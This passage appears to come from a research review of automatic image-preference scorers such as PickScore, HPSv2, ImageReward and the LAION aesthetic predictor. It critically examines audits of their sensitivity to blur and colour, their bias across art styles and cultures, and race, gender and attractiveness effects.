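Resizing also limits how far Xu's blur results generalise. A blur of σ = 3 on a picture 1,024 pixels wide shrinks to σ = 0.66 in the 224-pixel input, where it would be barely noticeable, but a picture already 224 pixels wide keeps the full blur. PickScore might therefore score blurred pictures higher only when they are small, and not at the larger sizes that current generators produce.

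### Missing tests and the overall pattern

I found no direct test of overall saturation, contrast or resolution on fixed pictures for any of these scorers. Xu's shrinking and enlarging of pictures comes closest to a resolution test. Hong and colleagues got over-saturated pictures by training on HPS, which fits the inpainting results, but both findings come from trained generators.

A saturation test would be easy to run on the same 210 photographs. It would multiply a and b by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, keep L fixed, and compare the scores at the two extremes. If the inpainting studies are right, HPSv2 should score the vivid versions higher and PickScore should score the muted versions higher. The test needs both extremes because PickScore and the LAION predictor already penalise many edits, so a lower score for the vivid version alone could be due to the editing rather than the saturation.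 A contrast test would instead stretch or squeeze L around its mean, and a resolution test would score each picture at several sizes.

In the table, "tuned" marks evidence from generators trained on the scorer, and "claimed" marks a statement without a direct test. The other entries come from scoring pictures directly. Among these, the brightness entries cover lightness shifts only to the skin or the background, not to the whole picture. The HPSv2 column includes HPSv2.1.

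| Property | CLIPScore | LAION predictor | PickScore | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Claimed: underexposed | Lower for shifts either way | Lower for shifts either way; tuned: dimmer than HPSv2 | No clear effect; claimed: overexposed | Slightly higher for lighter skin; tuned: brighter than PickScore |
| Saturation | No test found | No test found | Tuned: more muted than HPSv2 | No test found | Tuned: more vivid than PickScore |
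| Contrast | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found | No test found |
| Detail from elaborated prompts | Lower | Higher | Almost unchanged; tuned: conflicting | Slightly lower | Almost unchanged; tuned: conflicting |
| Blur | No test found | Much lower | Higher when strong | Lower | Higher |
| Hue | No test found | Lower when rotated | Lower when rotated; claimed: purple | Slightly higher when rotated | Slightly higher when rotated; claimed: reddish |
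| Resolution | No test found | No test found | No direct test; higher after shrinking and enlarging | No test found | No test found |

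## Artistic styles and the cultures they come from

A painting's style largely determines its colours, sharpness and detail, so a scorer that rewards some of those properties will tend to favour some styles. Most of the direct evidence concerns the LAION predictor. Taylor and colleagues used it to score 81,444 images from WikiArt, a volunteer-edited art encyclopedia, and 249,351 public-domain images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art. They counted how many reached 6.5, the usual threshold for a high-quality image. They also took a set of about 1.2 billion web images that the predictor had already filtered, and compared the captions of those above 6.5 with the captions across the whole set.

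### Painting styles

WikiArt's artists are mostly Western and worked between the mid-1800s and the mid-1900s. Each work has a style, which describes its form, and a genre, which describes its subject. The table shows some of the highest- and lowest-scoring styles and genres.

| Style or genre | Median score | Images at 6.5 or above | All images | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | 5.87 | 634 | 10,733 | 5.9 |
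| Romanticism | 5.87 | 371 | 7,019 | 5.3 |
| Impressionism | 5.89 | 646 | 13,060 | 4.9 |
| Cubism | 5.50 | 12 | 2,235 | 0.5 |
| Pop Art | 5.05 | 2 | 1,483 | 0.1 |
| Abstract Expressionism | 4.96 | 0 | 2,782 | 0 |
| Cityscape | 5.97 | 539 | 4,602 | 11.7 |
| Portrait | 5.90 | 693 | 14,112 | 4.9 |
| Landscape | 5.87 | 505 | 13,358 | 3.8 |
| Illustration | 5.36 | 11 | 1,902 | 0.6 |
| Nude painting | 5.45 | 3 | 1,923 | 0.2 |
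| Abstract painting | 4.94 | 0 | 4,968 | 0 |

Differences between styles look larger in the share of paintings that reach 6.5 than in the median scores. Cubism's median is only 0.37 points below Realism's, but a Realist painting is 11 times as likely to reach 6.5, because that cut-off is far above both medians and few works of either style reach it. The medians better show how the predictor treats a typical painting. The shares matter more to someone who filters training data at 6.5, since the filtered data will contain no Abstract Expressionism.

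Edouard Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French city streets, account for much of the cityscape result. Of Cortès's 214 works, 208 reached 6.5, as did 168 of Blanchard's 170. If WikiArt labels all their works as cityscapes, leaving the two out cuts the share of cityscapes that reached 6.5 from 11.7 to 3.9 per cent, about the same as for landscapes. The contrast between styles depends less on them. Even if all their works counted as Realism, 258 of the remaining 10,349 Realist works (2.5 per cent) would still reach 6.5. Far more influential artists scored lower. One of Picasso's 762 works reached 6.5, and none of Warhol's 107 or Dalí's 479 did.

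### Does the predictor measure photorealism?

Taylor and colleagues suggest that the predictor is better described as a measure of photorealism than of aesthetic quality. The gap between Realism and abstract styles supports this reading, as does the predictor's training set, which was mostly photographs. They object to researchers treating a description of how images can look as a standard for how they ought to look, though not to measuring photorealism itself.

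Other results in the same audit fit a preference for realism less well. Impressionist paintings, with their visible brushwork, have about the same median score as Realist ones. In the museum's collection, 15 of 6,685 images in the Photographs department (0.2 per cent) scored 6.5 or higher, against 35 of 2,289 European paintings (1.5 per cent), though many of those photographs are old and may have faded. Japanese woodblock prints, which use outlines and flat areas of colour, did well. Dalí painted impossible scenes with nearly photographic precision, but his median of 5.17 is below Cubism's.

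"Recognisable scenes of conventional subjects" might better describe what scores highly. Taylor and colleagues also inspected 97 randomly sampled images across the three collections. All 27 that scored 6.5 or more showed landscapes or nature, cityscapes, or people. Of the 40 that scored below 5.5, half showed inanimate objects and seven were abstract. The sample is small, and subject and style are correlated in it, as they are in WikiArt, where many Realist works are landscapes or portraits. Comparing Realist with Cubist portraits would show how much of the difference in scores comes from style alone.

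### Style categories in other scorers' benchmarks

HPSv2's benchmark has 800 prompts in each of four styles. Averaging the published results of Wu and colleagues over their 20 generators gives 26.9 for photographs, 26.8 for animation, and 26.3 for both concept art and paintings. These small differences don't establish a preference for photographs and animation, because each style has its own prompts and pairwise training lets scores shift by a different constant for each prompt. The generators may also be worse at painting. The gap between photographs and animation depends on the generator. GLIDE, the weakest of the 20, scored 1.16 points higher on photographs than on animation, while Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, one of the strongest, scored 0.25 higher on animation.

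*CHATS* (2025), a paper on tuning generators to people's preferences, reports three scorers' results on anime and concept-art prompts. Comparing how much each score rose when the generator improved removes the offsets between styles, because the prompts stayed the same. When the paper's method replaced ordinary Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2's average rose by 8.1 points for both styles, while PickScore's rose by 1.92 for anime and 1.33 for concept art. The two scorers therefore differ in how they respond to the styles, but these results don't show which is closer to people's judgments of the pictures.

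The HPSv3 benchmark has 12 categories, mostly subjects rather than styles. Across the 11 generators that Ma and colleagues tested, the average scores were 9.0 for characters, 8.1 for arts, 8.0 for natural scenery and 7.6 for design. Unlike with the LAION predictor, landscapes get no obvious bonus here, although the category averages again come from different prompts. HPSv3 also gave low scores to many real paintings, and the examples that Guo and colleagues show include both abstract and representational works.

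None of these benchmarks compares styles fairly. A fair comparison would require the same scene as a photograph, an anime frame, an illustration and an abstract painting, with each picture scored against a prompt that names its style and people's votes on the same pictures. Some uses of image generators are missing from all of the benchmarks. Wu and colleagues note that theirs has no category for logos or graphic design, where people judge pictures by different criteria.

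### Museum collections

Taylor and colleagues used the Metropolitan Museum images to compare art from many more places than WikiArt covers. Only 177 of the 249,351 images scored at least 6.5, so the table also gives the number that scored at least 6.

| Department | All images | Median score | At 6 or above | At 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Paintings | 2,289 | 5.73 | 483 | 35 |
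| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.40 | 548 | 15 |
| Drawings and Prints | 60,889 | 5.06 | 435 | 13 |
| Asian Art | 30,597 | 4.93 | 1,240 | 60 |
| The American Wing | 12,292 | 4.86 | 474 | 49 |
| European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 4.72 | 12 | 1 |
| Arts of Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Egyptian Art | 13,269 | 4.65 | 3 | 0 |
| Islamic Art | 13,054 | 4.56 | 15 | 0 |
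| Ancient West Asian Art | 6,093 | 4.41 | 1 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman Art | 30,011 | 4.29 | 7 | 0 |

No African, Islamic or Egyptian image scored 6.5 or higher. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor rates western art above art from most of the world, and they connect this to an "imperial gaze", the judging of art by white, western taste. They also note a confound, since the predictor may favour flat, figurative pictures over physical objects.

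Their own table suggests that the comparison between departments is largely one between paintings and photographs of objects such as vases. The department of European sculpture and decorative arts, which is western but full of objects, had one image above 6.5 out of 37,709. At that rate, the African, American and Oceanian department would have about 0.2 images above 6.5, so finding none is almost no evidence of how the predictor treats African art. Greek and Roman art, the root of the western tradition, has the lowest median of any department. At the lower mark of 6, Islamic art passed more often than European sculpture did (0.11 per cent against 0.03).

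Japanese art is the exception among non-western collections. Of the 177 passing images, 72 are oil paintings, 60 are Japanese woodblock prints, 26 are watercolours and 15 are photographs. Hokusai and Hiroshige, both known for landscapes, made 55 of the prints. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to western artists' long fascination with Japanese art. A simpler explanation is that the prints are flat pictures of landscapes, which the predictor scores highly anyway.

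Flatness can't fully explain which images pass, though. The museum also holds many Chinese ink landscapes, but ink painting is not among the media of the passing images. This may reflect a cultural bias or a bias toward colour. One could test this by comparing only flat landscapes, using the museum's record of each work's medium.

*Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models* (2026) evaluates critiques of artworks written by 15 vision-language models. Critiques of Chinese art got marks 0.74 standard deviations lower than critiques of Western art, and 13 of the 15 models did worse on Chinese art. For landscapes alone, the gap was 0.93. The marks are for the writing, so they don't show that such a model would score a Chinese painting lower, but they suggest that scorers built on vision-language models, such as HPSv3, may have less relevant knowledge to draw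 on when judging one.

### Captions about women, men and religions

For the web images, Taylor and colleagues had only captions to work with, which they compared using pointwise mutual information (PMI), the measure described earlier. Suppose a collection has 1,000,000 captions, 500 of them for high-scoring images, and a word occurs in 20,000. If the word had nothing to do with the score, about 20,000 × 500 / 1,000,000 = 10 of the high-scoring captions would contain it. If 30 do, then

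PMI = ln [0.00003 / (0.02 × 0.0005)] = ln 3 ≈ 1.10

and if only four do, the PMI is ln 0.4, or about −0.92. The real proportions are similar, since about 625,000 of the 1.2 billion images reached 6.5.

The pattern for "woman" or "women" had the highest PMI of all the identity terms and matched the most high-scoring captions, 15,706. Captions that mention men, Jews or Muslims were less likely than chance to score above the cutoff, while those that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians were more likely. Terms for LGBTQ+ people were also under-represented, and the counts were small: 102 captions matched the pattern for "gay", 20 for "lesbian", nine for "transgender", two for "bisexual" and none for "non-binary". A PMI based on two captions is close to meaningless, but the counts show how rarely these words accompany the images that researchers use to fine-tune generators.

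PMI does not show whether the predictor responds to the people in the pictures. Besides the unstated whiteness discussed earlier, it can reflect where the images come from. The 25 most common websites supply about 36 per cent of the whole dataset, and they are mainly online shops, stock-image libraries and web hosts. Among images scoring above 6.5, the top 25 supply about 52 per cent and include sites such as DeviantArt and 500px, where artists and photographers show or sell their work. A word that is common in shop listings will therefore tend to have a low PMI whoever is in the picture. "Men's running shoes" presumably matches the pattern for men, and "women's running shoes" the pattern for women, so shop listings can't easily explain why women had the highest PMI, but they could explain part of the low figure for men. Repeating the count within a single website would help to separate the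 effect of the source from the effect of the people shown.

All of these figures also compare only images that the predictor had already scored at 4.5 or higher. If that cutoff removed more pictures of some groups than of others, the PMI would not show it.

Taylor and colleagues read the result for women as a "male gaze", the tradition in western art of painting women to please a male viewer. The caption counts show only that women are mentioned more often, not how the pictures depict them. In WikiArt, nude paintings were among the lowest-scoring genres, with three of 1,923 above the mark. This counts against the male-gaze reading, since one would most expect it to apply to nudes.

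### Prompts from ten countries

The evidence on preference-trained scorers and culture is about how well they agree with local raters. *CulturalFrames* (2025) collected 983 prompts about family, greetings, etiquette, religion and important dates in ten countries, including India, Iran, Brazil and Poland. Four models generated 3,637 images, and three raters from the relevant country judged each one. The raters often disagreed with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.42 on overall quality. The best automatic scorer, VIEScore, which prompts GPT-4o for a score and a reason, had a correlation of 0.31 with the raters, and UnifiedReward had 0.28. HPSv2 did relatively poorly, and CLIPScore was weak throughout.

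*CulturalFrames* attributes HPSv2's result to the limited range of people and prompts behind its training data. That may be right, but a difference in raters' priorities could also explain it. The overall scores from *CulturalFrames* raters followed faithfulness (correlation 0.68) more closely than image quality (0.45), whereas HPSv2's raters usually had to put quality first. The explanation is also complicated by evidence that general preference data can help on cultural prompts. UnifiedReward's training data did not target cultural scenes, yet training on that data doubled its backbone's correlation with the *CulturalFrames* raters' overall scores, from 0.14 to 0.28.

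A low correlation also doesn't show whether a scorer favours western-looking scenes or is just noisy. The raters' comments give a more specific reason to expect unequal treatment. In Canada, Poland, Germany and Brazil, about two-thirds of the complaints concerned something the prompt had named. In Japan and Iran, only about a third did, and the rest concerned things a local person would expect without being told, such as the right ritual or clothing. For example, a picture of a Hindu wedding without a sacred fire can match every word of its prompt. Scorers that check a picture against the prompt's words will therefore miss more of the Japanese and Iranian raters' complaints than of the Canadian raters' complaints.

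*Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* (Chang and Chen, 2026) turned these ratings into 3,323 pairs of images, each for a single prompt, and checked how often each scorer preferred the image that local raters had rated higher.

| Scorer | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 52.6 |
| PickScore | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.5 |
| VQAScore | 76.8 |
| Chang and Chen's scorer | 83.5 |

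PickScore's 68.0 per cent on cultural prompts is not far below the 70.5 per cent it gets on its own test set. But the comparison makes PickScore look somewhat better than it is, because Chang and Chen removed the pairs with the closest ratings. VQAScore beat PickScore on these prompts, although it is worse at predicting people's choices on ImageReward's test set, which again suggests that Chang and Chen's raters cared most about faithfulness.

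A scorer could also get many of the pairs right without knowing anything about the cultures. In *CulturalFrames*, raters gave GPT-Image 0.85 out of 1 for faithfulness and Flux 0.63, so a scorer that preferred GPT-Image's general look would often pick the winner. Comparing only images from the same generator would remove that shortcut.

Chang and Chen's own scorer receives the prompt and a fixed instruction to look for culturally expected details. When they removed the instruction, the scorer's accuracy fell from 83.5 to 74.7 per cent, below VQAScore's. Part of that drop may come from testing the scorer without an instruction it always had in training. Giving VIEScore the human raters' guidelines, which also mention unstated expectations, raised its correlation with the raters on faithfulness only from 0.30 to 0.32.

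## Race, gender and occupation

Three research groups have tested widely used scorers for racial and gender bias by scoring pictures that differ mainly in the person shown. Their results on race conflict, most sharply for HPS.

### Matched people under four kinds of prompt

In the broadest audit, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored images of matched people from CausalFace, SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS with PickScore, ImageReward, HPS, VQAScore and CLIP. Most prompts read "A photo of a ... person", with the blank filled by a word from one of the first three lists below.

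| Prompt family | What the words describe | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotype Content Model | Warmth and competence, two dimensions psychologists use to study stereotypes | friendly, intelligent |
| ABC model | Agency (status and power), beliefs, and communion (kindness and honesty) | wealthy, meek, religious, dishonest |
| DALL-Eval descriptors | Words from an earlier audit of image generators | seductive, exotic |
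| Occupations | Jobs | nurse, receptionist, handyman |

No prompt mentions race or gender, so everyone in a matched set fits the prompt equally well. In SocialCounterfactuals and PAIRS, each occupation prompt went only with pictures of people doing that job. CausalFace shows only faces, so its pictures carry no information about the job apart from the person's appearance.

The regression also measures the interaction between race and gender. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a White man scores 0.30, a White woman 0.10 and a Black man 0.05. The gender gap is −0.20 and the race gap is −0.25. Adding both gaps to the White man's score gives an expected −0.15 for a Black woman. If she scores −0.35, the interaction is −0.20, a penalty beyond the two gaps combined.

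HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, and White men above White women, even for negative prompts such as "dishonest". CLIP generally ranked Black people lowest. VQAScore ranked White people above Black people for positive prompts and below them for negative ones.

### Gaps that depend on the prompt

Abdel Magid and colleagues take the constant order under HPS and ImageReward as a sign of a built-in preference for White people. VQAScore's reversal is better evidence of a racial stereotype, because an accidental difference between the pictures can't easily explain it. Su and colleagues' split of a score into a picture-only part a(x) and a matching part m(x, p) shows why. For a White person's picture w and a Black person's picture b,

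gap(p) = [a(w) − a(b)] + [m(w, p) − m(b, p)]

If w has better lighting, a(w) is higher, which widens the gap by the same amount for every prompt. Subtracting the gap for a negative prompt from the gap for a positive one removes that amount, as the invented scores below show.

| Prompt | w | b | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A photo of an honest person" | 0.62 | 0.55 | +0.07 |
| "A photo of a dishonest person" | 0.40 | 0.46 | −0.06 |

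The gaps differ by 0.13, which can't be explained by an advantage that depends only on the pictures, because that would affect both gaps equally. Some feature of the pictures would have to affect the scores for the two words differently. Smiling might do this if the White people in the set smiled more often.

HPS and ImageReward show the opposite pattern. The gap persists whatever the prompt, so it could still be due to the lighting or styling of the pictures.

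### Occupations

Abdel Magid and colleagues compared the gender gap in scores for each occupation with women's share of that job in US Bureau of Labor Statistics data, using women's 47.1 per cent share of overall employment as the dividing line. They found that scores favour the gender that holds most of the jobs. Nurse and receptionist were among the prompts with the largest gaps in favour of women, and handyman was among those with the largest gaps in favour of men.

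Occupations also produced the largest gaps of any prompt family. Averaged over the scorers, 27.4 of the 30 prompts with the largest gender gaps were occupations, as were 23.4 of the 30 with the largest interactions between race and gender. These counts would mean less if most of the prompts were occupations. In SocialCounterfactuals, where the occupation gaps were smaller, words for low status ("meek", "poor") and descriptors such as "thug" and "terrorist" were prominent among the prompts with the largest gaps. Race gaps there were also large for words about political and religious outlook, such as "liberal".

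CausalFace uses the same faces for every job, so a flaw in the pictures could raise all the men's scores but could not make the gap between men's and women's scores follow employment statistics. A constant advantage for the male pictures, added to that gap, could explain why male faces often scored higher even for majority-female jobs. This advantage could come from a general preference for men or from the way the generator drew them.

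### Raising the score by changing the noise

Abdel Magid and colleagues also used noise optimization to find out which way a scorer pushes a picture whose prompt leaves race and gender open. The procedure had four steps:

1. FLUX.1-dev drew three reference pictures for each of 120 combinations of four races, two genders and 15 occupations, from prompts such as "photo of a Black female doctor working in a hospital".
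2. A search of 400 steps looked for starting noise from which a faster generator would draw a similar person when the prompt said only "photo of a doctor working in a hospital".
3. Another 100 steps adjusted that noise to raise the score.
4. A classifier labelled the person's race and gender before and after step 3.

The following results are averages over three fast generators. Optimizing for HPS changed the label of 89.2 per cent of pictures first labelled non-White to White, compared with 76.1 per cent for ImageReward and 36.2 per cent for CLIP. Pictures first labelled White nearly always kept that label. Optimizing for ImageReward also changed more than 39 per cent of female labels to male, and optimizing for CLIP changed more than 26 per cent.

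The three percentages can't be used to rank the scorers by strength of preference, because the optimization gave HPS's score a weight of 5, ImageReward's 1 and CLIP's 0.01, and the scores are on different scales. A larger weight for CLIP might have changed more pictures.

The generators rarely draw diverse people for prompts like these, which is why step 2 was necessary. A more basic worry is therefore that almost any further change to the noise might return the picture to the person the generator usually draws. If this were simple drift, it should also have happened when Abdel Magid and colleagues lowered the score instead of raising it. But non-White people mostly kept their labels, and for HPS and ImageReward more people of other races became Black.

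The problem with the classifier is harder to dismiss, because the classifier is itself CLIP. Abdel Magid and colleagues averaged CLIP's image vectors for eight groups of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had stated their own race and gender. A generated picture gets the label of the group whose average is closest. This avoids training a separate race classifier, but CLIP's vectors also reflect lighting, background and style. If raising a score makes a picture brighter and more like a studio portrait, the label could change even if the person's features barely do. If lowering the score makes the picture darker, the label could move towards "Black", so the reversed test does not remove this problem.

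The search in step 2 also used a CLIP ViT-H/14, the architecture on which HPSv2 and PickScore are built. The result for CLIP is the most open to doubt, since one version of CLIP supplied the score and another judged the outcome. ImageReward's 76.1 per cent is less open to doubt because its backbone is BLIP, though the labels still came from CLIP. Having people label the pictures before and after would provide an independent check.

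### Votes and activity scenes

The preference data might explain why a scorer favours one group. In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) studied bias in video generators and also examined image scorers and the votes used to train them. They used vision-language models to label the people in HPDv2 and Pick-a-Pic, then kept image pairs showing one of 42 activities, such as baking or fishing.

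In pairs with a man in one picture and a woman in the other, HPDv2's raters tended to choose the man for 18 of 26 activities, and Pick-a-Pic's users tended to choose the woman for 11 of 18. These counts are weak evidence, because if a coin toss decided which way each activity leaned, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would happen about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 11 to 7 about half the time.

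Cai and colleagues also report a strong preference for White people, at 43.3 per cent in HPDv2 and 40.1 per cent in Pick-a-Pic. These are shares of the people depicted, which do not show a preference on their own. If White people made up the same shares in the rejected images, the raters had no preference for them. The figures may only reflect how often the generators produced images of White people.

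To test the scorers, Cai and colleagues had FLUX draw 100 pictures for each prompt of the form "An East Asian woman is baking cookies in a cozy kitchen". They scored each picture against the same prompt with "person" in place of "woman", converted the scores to standard deviations, and subtracted the women's average from the men's. For race, they drew "An East Asian person is baking ..." and scored it against "A person is baking ...". They then turned the seven groups' average scores z into shares that sum to 1:

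P(group) = exp(z for that group) / (sum of exp(z) over all seven groups)

A group's deviation is the difference between this share and one seventh. The table gives the deviation in percentage points, averaged over the 42 activities. Positive gender gaps favour men.

| Scorer | Gender gap | White | Black | Latino | East Asian | Southeast Asian | Indian | Middle Eastern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
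| CLIP | −0.07 | +1.8 | 0.0 | −0.1 | +1.4 | +0.9 | −3.0 | −1.1 |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | −4.2 | −0.7 | +2.4 | −0.3 | −1.0 | +0.7 | +3.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | −1.9 | −3.2 | +3.8 | +0.9 | −1.0 | −0.8 | +2.1 |
| PickScore | −0.12 | +0.7 | +2.8 | −1.2 | +3.2 | +1.2 | −3.9 | −2.7 |

HPSv2.0's large preference for men is the clearest result. It appears for all seven groups and differs significantly from CLIP's slight lean towards women. The average gender gaps of PickScore and HPSv2.1 don't differ significantly from CLIP's, so there is little sign that preference training moved either scorer towards women overall.

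HPSv2.0 gave White people the lowest scores of the seven racial groups, with a deviation of −4.2 points. If the other six groups scored equally, White people scored about 0.4 standard deviations below them. This result contradicts Abdel Magid and colleagues' ranking. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that HPDv2's raters preferred White people, since HPSv2.0 was trained on those raters' preferences.

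Cai and colleagues also conclude that preference training reduced diversity, but none of the three preference-trained scorers differs significantly from CLIP on their measure, Simpson's index. The index is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the chance that two random draws come from different groups. Its maximum for seven groups is 0.857, when all shares are equal, and all four scorers fall between 0.847 and 0.850.

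Cai and colleagues also showed that votes can create a gender preference. They built 2.94 million pairs from the same FLUX pictures, each with a man and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing. A scorer trained with the man always marked as the winner had a gender gap of +1.53, and one trained with the woman always marked as the winner had a gap of −0.74. Real preference data are far less one-sided, so the experiment does not show how much of HPSv2.0's gap comes from votes.

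They then tuned a video generator on each scorer. Before tuning, about 90 per cent of the people in its videos were men. Tuning raised this share to 96 per cent with HPSv2.0 and lowered it to 61 per cent with HPSv2.1 and 69 per cent with PickScore. Each change matched the direction of that scorer's gender gap.

Tuning a video generator on HPSv2.0 seems to have hardly changed the share of White people it showed, despite HPSv2.0's low scores for White people in still pictures. Cai and colleagues report that the over-representation of White people fell from 0.64 to 0.37 with HPSv2.0 and to 0.43 with HPSv2.1. But the deviations they list for each generator add up to zero, which happens only if the "equal share" is recalculated from the groups that still appear. Four groups appeared before tuning and two after tuning on either version. On that reading, the share of White people was about 89 per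 cent before tuning, 87 per cent after HPSv2.0 and 93 per cent after HPSv2.1.

### MJ-Bench and equal scores

Chen, Du and colleagues (2024), in *MJ-Bench*, measured how unequal the scores are without asking which group comes out ahead. Their bias test covers 80 occupations and 60 university subjects. For each occupation, they edited a starting picture to vary the person's age, race, gender, nationality and religion, which gives more than a thousand possible combinations. For subjects they varied only age, race and gender. An unbiased scorer should give every version the same score. They use three measures, each of which reaches 100 per cent when all the scores are equal:

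- accuracy, the share of pairs whose scores differ by less than a set threshold
- the dispersion score, 1 − σ/μ, where μ is the average score and σ is the standard deviation
- the equality score, 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a measure economists use for income inequality

| Scorer | Accuracy (%) | Dispersion score (%) | Equality score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic predictor | 61.4 | 85.7 | 92.1 |
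| CLIPScore | 57.4 | 76.3 | 86.9 |
| HPSv2.1 | 55.0 | 77.9 | 87.6 |
| ImageReward | 40.9 | 73.7 | 85.3 |
| PickScore | 31.0 | 66.5 | 81.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, a general vision-language model | 83.7 | 70.4 | 88.7 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 82.5 | 92.8 |

PickScore looks the most biased of the dedicated scorers, but the measures depend on each scorer's scale. Two pictures with scores of 20.0 and 20.5 have a dispersion score of 98.8 per cent. Subtracting 19 from both scores lowers the dispersion score to 80 per cent without changing any preference. PickScore's raw scores lie near 20, and a dispersion score of 66.5 per cent would need a spread of about 7 points, so Chen and colleagues presumably rescaled the scores first, in which case the result depends on how they rescaled them.

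A scorer can also do well on this test by barely distinguishing between pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the highest accuracy in the table, gave many pairs nearly the same score on MJ-Bench's separate test of faithfulness. It picked the better picture in only 22.0 per cent of those pairs when ties counted as errors, against 50.8 per cent with ties left out. PickScore separates pictures by wider margins, which improves its results on faithfulness but lowers its accuracy here.

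A human evaluation gives a partial check. Chen and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from six judges, and people ranked the pictures from least to most biased. The version tuned on HPSv2.1 came second, behind GPT-4o's, although HPSv2.1 had the second-lowest accuracy of the six. GPT-4-vision had the highest accuracy, 79.0 per cent, but the version tuned on it came fourth. Equal scores on edited portraits therefore do not reliably predict how biased people find a generator tuned on those scores.

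### Why the audits disagree

MJ-Bench does not report the direction of bias, but the other audits can be compared with Xu's test, which changed only the skin lightness of real faces.

| Scorer | Matched people (Abdel Magid and colleagues) | Activity scenes (Cai and colleagues) | Skin lightness, real faces (Xu) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | White highest, Asian lowest | White lowest (v2.0), Black lowest (v2.1) | Very slightly higher for lighter skin (v2) |
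| ImageReward | White highest, Asian lowest | Not tested | No clear lean |
| PickScore | Smaller gaps | East Asian highest, Indian lowest | No clear lean |
| CLIP | Black generally lowest | White highest, Indian lowest | Not tested |

For HPS, the first two columns could disagree because of the pictures. Cai and colleagues had FLUX draw each group separately, so the pictures of Latino and White bakers may differ in lighting, clothes and kitchen as well as in ethnicity. Their check does not establish their claim that the benchmark isolates the scorer's preferences from the generator's quirks. Three annotators looked at 100 pictures and a majority confirmed the intended attributes in 97, but they did not judge whether the pictures were otherwise equally good. The matched sets control for more of these differences. The prompts also differ, since one study used adjectives and jobs and the other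 a sentence about an activity, and HPS may score a close-up of a face differently from a small figure in a kitchen.

Xu's edits did not change hair or face shape, so the result is compatible with either column. Abdel Magid and colleagues considered using skin tone as a stand-in for race but dropped it because the estimates depended heavily on the generator's lighting and ignored features such as hair texture. Results on synthetic faces did not carry over to photographs, which Xu regards as numerical support for the concern about lighting.

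The same evidence also casts doubt on the matched sets, which are synthetic too. If a generator lights people of different races differently, the lighting can affect a ranking by race as easily as an estimate of skin tone. No study in the table measured scores by race on real photographs of comparable people. Xu used real photographs but compared how each group's scores changed with editing, not how high they were.

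| Design | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Matched people | Whether a gap changes with the prompt | Whether a constant gap comes from the person or from the rest of the picture |
| Noise optimization | Which way a score pushes a picture when the prompt leaves race open | How large the preference is on ordinary pictures |
| Activity scenes | How a scorer rates one generator's pictures of each group | Whether the generator draws every group equally well |
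| Equality of scores | How much scores vary across edited versions of a person | Which group benefits, or whether scorers on different scales differ |
| Skin lightness on photographs | The effect of lightness alone | The effect of hair, face shape or a prompt that names a job |

The difference in effect size may partly reflect how strongly each test optimizes the score. In Xu's test, HPSv2 responded only slightly to lightness, but choosing the best of four images by its score still produced noticeably lighter faces. A hundred steps of noise optimization push the score much harder than a choice among four, so a small lean could be enough to change most of the faces. This explains ImageReward's results less well. Its best-of-four picks showed no significant shift in skin tone on real faces, while optimizing for it changed the label of three-quarters of the non-White people. Either ImageReward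 responds to features other than lightness, or part of that shift comes from the generators and the CLIP classifier.

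## Attractive faces and sexualized bodies

Mannering and colleagues' two AI-generated portraits, whose scores appeared earlier, share a pose and layout. Stable Diffusion v1.5, released in 2022, generated the first from the prompt "a photo of an attractive face". The researchers then blurred that picture and had GPT-Image-2, a 2026 model, restore it as an unattractive face. The first portrait has misshapen irises, odd teeth and over-smoothed skin, while the second has no obvious faults. Even so, all four scorers scored the first one higher when given the neutral prompt "a photo of a face".

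The researchers chose this pair as an illustration, so it is weak evidence by itself. They claim more broadly that people mistake a good-looking face for a good picture, and that preference-trained scorers learn the same mistake. Psychologists call the general tendency the attractiveness halo effect. Dion, Berscheid and Walster described in 1972 how people credit good-looking strangers with unrelated qualities such as kindness, intelligence or success. In 2025, Makowski and colleagues found a similar effect on a judgment closer to picture quality. They briefly showed people real faces and asked which were AI-generated, and people more often judged the attractive ones to be real.

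*When Algorithms Play Favorites* (Doh, Gulati et al., 2025) found that image generators also tend to make faces more attractive for prompts about intelligence and trustworthiness. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (Doh, Gulati et al., 2026) reports the same link in 26,400 faces from two versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Ranking faces for fidelity

Mannering and colleagues recruited 47 participants through Prolific, an online panel. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces, either by "image fidelity/quality" or by "aesthetic preference". Two faces in each set were celebrity photographs from CelebA-HQ, and the other two came from a generator trained on such photographs. Participants then rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

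The main analysis uses only the two photographs in each set, so differences between real and generated pictures can't affect it. For each ranking, the researchers subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one, then averaged the differences for each participant. If attractiveness were unrelated to ranking, these averages would centre on zero. They were above zero under both instructions (p = 0.0018 for fidelity and 0.0006 for aesthetic preference).

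The fidelity result matters more, because picking the better-looking person is reasonable when someone is asked for an aesthetic preference but not when they are asked to judge the quality of the photograph. The effect was weaker under the fidelity instruction, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the paper reports p-values and not the average gap in ratings. If the groups were about the same size, each had only about two dozen people.

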